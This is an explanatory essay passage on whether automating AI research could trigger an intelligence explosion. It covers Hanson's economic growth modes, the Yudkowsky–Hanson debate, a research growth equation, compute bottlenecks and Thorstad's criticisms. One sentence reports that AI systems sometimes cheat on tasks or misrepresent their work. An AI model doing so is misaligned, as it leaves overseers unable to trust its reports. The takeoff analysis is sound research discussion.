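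| What grew | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million years ago | about 150-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The brain figure combines two trends. The largest animals doubled in mass every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Brain mass rises with roughly the two-thirds power of body mass, so the number of brain doublings per million years is

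*1/50 + (2/3) ÷ 70 ≈ 1/34*

If the next speedup is as large as one of the last three, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave a wider range of a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), but the article's doubling time of 15 years and speedups of 60-fold to 250-fold give about three weeks to three months.

He expected the cause to be computer copies of human brains. Human time and attention limit almost everything an economy does, and factories could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. Growth would speed up even if these workers were no cleverer than people and never improved.

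A doubling time based on three past speedups is hard to trust much. The data are also poor, since prehistoric output has to be guessed from prehistoric population. Someone who has modelled the same history doubts, in a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, that elaborate mathematics gives more insight here than ordinary debate. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who forecasts this way picks a different history to extend. Ray Kurzweil picked the steady improvement of computer chips and Hanson picked farming and industry, and they got different answers.

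Animal evolution hardly affects Hanson's forecast of speed. Without the first row of the table, the remaining two speedups still give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Animal evolution matters more to his forecast of when the next transition will come. Brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy doubles the same number of times, the next transition should come by about 2075. But there is no obvious reason why an economy would double as many times as brains did.

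Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what AI would add. Hanson modelled AI as additional workers, while Yudkowsky thought faster, larger and above all better-designed minds would matter more, because no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson replied that he had left these factors out of his model but had not assumed they were small.

### How have the two forecasts held up?

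Yudkowsky expected one AI system to race ahead of everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). That hasn't happened. Instead, people at several competing companies have improved AI enormously since 2013, using more and more computing power. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

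This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would develop before a takeoff. It doesn't refute "bottleneck or breakthrough", because that claim is about a system that improves itself without outside help, and people still do much of the research. AI's part in that research could grow smoothly for years, and progress could then speed up once people are no longer needed.

Hanson has so far been wrong about which technology would advance faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But Hanson's economic argument requires only cheap workers that companies can copy, and language models could fill that role too. His prediction that the world economy will double every few weeks hasn't come true, but he allowed several more decades for it.

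He also seems to have been closer to the truth about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. Hominins got far ahead of chimpanzees partly because useful hominin genes could not spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky himself listed conditions that would make a lead in AI grow in the same way, such as secret research and code that works in only one system. Companies do keep secrets, but ideas still reach competitors through their staff, papers and products.

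### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for how quickly research improves a technology, and several recent papers apply it to AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as

*dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>*

The symbols mean:

- *A* is how efficient AI software is, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising.
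- *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* (delta) is how productive each unit of it is.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because they duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. If it is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a year.

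Once AI systems do all the research, labour depends on the technology. With computing power *C*, the amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives

*dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>*

If *C* stays fixed, *δC<sup>λ</sup>* is a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes

*dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, where r = 1 + λ − β*

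The percentage growth rate therefore rises when *r* is above 1, that is, when *λ* is larger than *β*. In that case, the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

If *A* starts at 1, its later value is

*A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)<sup>1/(1−r)</sup>*

or *e<sup>kt</sup>* when *r* is exactly 1. Suppose *A* begins by growing at a rate of 100% a year, so that *k* is 1 and *kt* is the number of years:

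| *kt* | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. By the fourth year, the highest value is about 165 times the lowest. So even with good data on the first year, a company might not know which case it was in.

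Progress in this model can be very fast even with diminishing returns. At *r* = 0.8, the growth rate falls from 100% a year to about 56% by the fourth year, but AI is by then 19 times as efficient as it was at the start.

The equation is about efficiency, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Having a hundred times as many AI researchers is not the same as having one that is far more intelligent. Real growth could be faster than the equation implies, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Some abilities could still lag, since even unlimited computing power might not help with tasks whose results nobody can reliably score.

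### What is the value of *r*?

Most researchers estimate a different quantity, *λ* ÷ *β*, which they confusingly also call *r*. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent in the growth equation, 1 + *λ* − *β*, is above 1, but the two values can differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research to estimate the ratio, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

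These estimates are very uncertain. The values of *λ* and *β* come from a period when people did the research, and their ratio has to stay above 1 as the easiest ideas run out for progress to keep accelerating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats software research in general as perhaps the best available substitute for data on leading AI companies. It concludes that returns could be high enough for *r* to exceed 1, but that the evidence isn't conclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

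#### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The biggest dispute is about how much the need for experiments would limit the speedup. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers doesn't supply more chips. Chan and colleagues think that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of human researchers. For a company that started with thousands, that would be about a thousand times as much labour. If its chips stayed the same, effective research effort would rise only about tenfold in a Cobb-Douglas model that gives compute a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third.

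| How labour and compute combine | Rise in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| Each can fully replace the other | More than 300-fold |
| Each can partly replace the other (labour has an exponent of 1/3) | 10-fold |
| Research needs both in fixed proportions | None, if compute was already scarce |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested which row is right, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, labour could easily replace compute, but in a second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, labour could hardly replace compute at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

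*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the middle row. It takes growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software, so with compute accounting for two-thirds of the input,

*1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95*

But automation increases only the labour part, which is about a third of the total. This lowers the effective ratio to about 0.3. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three would also put them well below 1. So whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed number of chips may depend more on this correction than on the original estimates.

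It may be too pessimistic. Better researchers may waste fewer experiments, as AlphaEvolve needed far fewer proposals than FunSearch. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and developers already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right.

### Why the length of the loop matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help design its successor until the system itself is finished. In the continuous equation, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this can't happen if every cycle of improvement takes the same time. Only a finite number of cycles can then be completed before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to *A*, however large.

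*A* can grow without limit before some date only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, while the improvements add up to an infinite total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite total of 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite.

Yudkowsky's simplest illustration meets both conditions. Suppose human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and computers become infinitely fast after 36 months. He didn't mean this literally. Some step in the work would eventually stop getting shorter. If no doubling could take less than a month, speeds would have risen 32-fold after about 35 months, and would then double every month.

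That would still be about a 4,000-fold increase every year, so takeoff could be very fast even if infinite growth is ruled out. A much smaller speedup could also be dangerous. An AI industry that worked ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would make a decade of progress every year.

A minimum generation time makes some dramatic forecasts implausible. *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence takes 17.9 months to grow a thousandfold, then becomes infinite three days later, at 18 months. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, so such a run would not fit into those last three days.

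Some loops are quicker because they don't include a large training run. Developers can train an existing model further, and an AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so their improvements probably run out soon. The longest loops, such as developing a new way to make chips, can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that growth will speed up while AI takes over the work from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the loops can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

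#### Human generations and AI generations

Training runs are shorter than human generations, but not by enough to explain why AI improves so much faster than hominins did. A three-month training run is about 100 times shorter than a human generation, which lasts about 25 years. The human lineage has gone through some 240,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee lineage, and that many three-month training runs, one after another, would take 60,000 years.

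AI improves far more per generation than a breeding population does. Developers can replace the whole design between one model and the next, while natural selection typically needs hundreds of generations to spread a single useful gene variant. Evolutionary rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve, even when adjusted for generation time.

Generation times also worked against an intelligence explosion in animals. Larger-brained primates start breeding later, so each generation took longer as brains grew. More capable AI systems might instead shorten the time needed to develop their successors, by making training more efficient.

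### How much AI research can AI already do?

AI now does a substantial part of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative, and it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In 2023, AI could only do research tasks that took an expert seconds, but it can now do some that take hours or days.

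These figures don't show how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only

*1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast*

The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or smaller, because people have to check its work. The figures come from a company that sells AI. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't raise productivity in practice. They judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

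By the same formula, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold at 90% automation to a hundredfold at 99%, so the last tasks to be automated matter a great deal. Progress could therefore look modest until AI can do nearly everything, and then become much faster within a short time. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

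#### Solving problems and choosing them

AI does best at research when it can measure success. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. AI agents can quickly test changes and keep the ones that work. This is a form of selection, but the changes they propose are much better than random mutations. An automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

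It is less clear how well AI can judge research ideas without testing them. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI has predicted better than experts which ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. But they also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

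Poor research judgement would matter most if compute is scarce. A million AI researchers who can't tell good ideas from bad ones need a very large number of experiments, and better judgement might reduce that to a few. Research judgement is therefore one of the more useful abilities to track, because it affects both how well extra researchers work in parallel and how much compute they need.

### Did progress slow down near the human level?

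Some people expect AI to improve quickly until it matches people and then slow down, because by then it will have learned most of what human data can teach it. Yudkowsky thought a slowdown at that point would be a strange coincidence. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, so he said he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*.

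Mathematics is one area where a slowdown in AI progress might show up. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But a contest has a maximum score, so results like this can't show how far AI can surpass people.

Yudkowsky points out that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, could compete with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in the 1990s. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was far stronger than Kasparov and used much less computing power than Deep Blue. Chess programs evidently didn't stop improving when they reached the level of the best players, which counts against the idea that human ability is a natural stopping point.

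Chess is weak evidence about most other fields because a computer can score the game, so AI systems can practise without people marking their work. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can check a proof. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it does so in general, and that fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive real-world tests. AI research is somewhere in between, because code gives quick feedback but researchers may learn the value of a new training method only from a large, expensive run.

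### Would the acceleration last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI might reach something like human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve faster and faster until it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its supporters have not provided it.

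His best evidence is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased research spending enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Giving the research to AI doesn't avoid this problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

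The growth equation already includes this effect as *β*. Falling productivity slows progress only if research labour doesn't grow fast enough to make up for it, and AI labour could grow much faster than the number of human researchers ever has. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even today's improvements in efficiency would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The drug figures don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but they make it unsafe to assume that *β* will stay small.

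Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow everything, and that energy, materials and the laws of physics will create several. This is a convincing argument against endless growth, but it is less useful for predicting the first few years.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, citing a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The chess and Go results are weak evidence because they are measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, but this objection doesn't cover the other fields. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, and asks in what sense computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This example mostly shows that "times as intelligent" has no clear meaning, which is a problem for confident forecasts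 on either side.

Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for lasting acceleration is stronger. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at designing machines than most people and invented something vastly more important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports the general point, since no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will keep accelerating. For example, a well-known model predicted in 1960 that world population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

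But takeoff could be fast without meeting Thorstad's definition of a singularity. If AI research sped up tenfold and then stopped accelerating, he would be right about the singularity, but society would still have to adapt each year to what would have been ten years of AI progress at the earlier pace.

### Which parts of the model can evolution inform?

Animal evolution is most relevant to *β*, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If outside effort stays constant, the growth equation implies that ability eventually rises in proportion to

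*time<sup>1/β</sup>*

If hominin intelligence rose in a straight line under steady selection, as in the first row of the table at the start of this section, then *β* is therefore 1 and *r* = 1 + *λ* − 1 = *λ*. Since *λ* can't be more than 1 in this model, AI progress would at best stay exponential. An explosion would be possible only if hominin intelligence rose faster than a straight line.

Yudkowsky thinks it may have, but he also accepts that selection for intelligence became stronger. Suppose ability rose with the square of time. Under constant selection, *β* would be 0.5, so growth would accelerate if *λ* were above 0.5. If selection strengthened steadily and its effect was proportional to its strength, *β* would be 1 and growth would not accelerate. The fossils are evidence against a very large *β* on the way from apes to humans, but we can't tell from them which of these happened,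 and the difference between 0.5 and 1 determines whether there is an explosion.

Another problem with using *β* from evolution is that it measures how hard improvements were for natural selection to find, and selection can get stuck where engineers do not. Freely rotating wheels, for instance, have evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. Yudkowsky expects any given improvement to be easier for engineers than for evolution, but he accepts that their difficulty curves could have different shapes. For example, the steps from ape to human could have been easy for evolution and only slightly easier for engineers.

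Evolution provides almost no information about the other parameters. *λ* depends on how much AI researchers duplicate each other's work, and animals don't do research on their own design. Whether labour can replace compute depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. The minimum generation time depends on training methods and chips, so the time a primate takes to mature doesn't help to estimate it.

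AI companies could measure all three. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that they also report their generation times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much progress they make.
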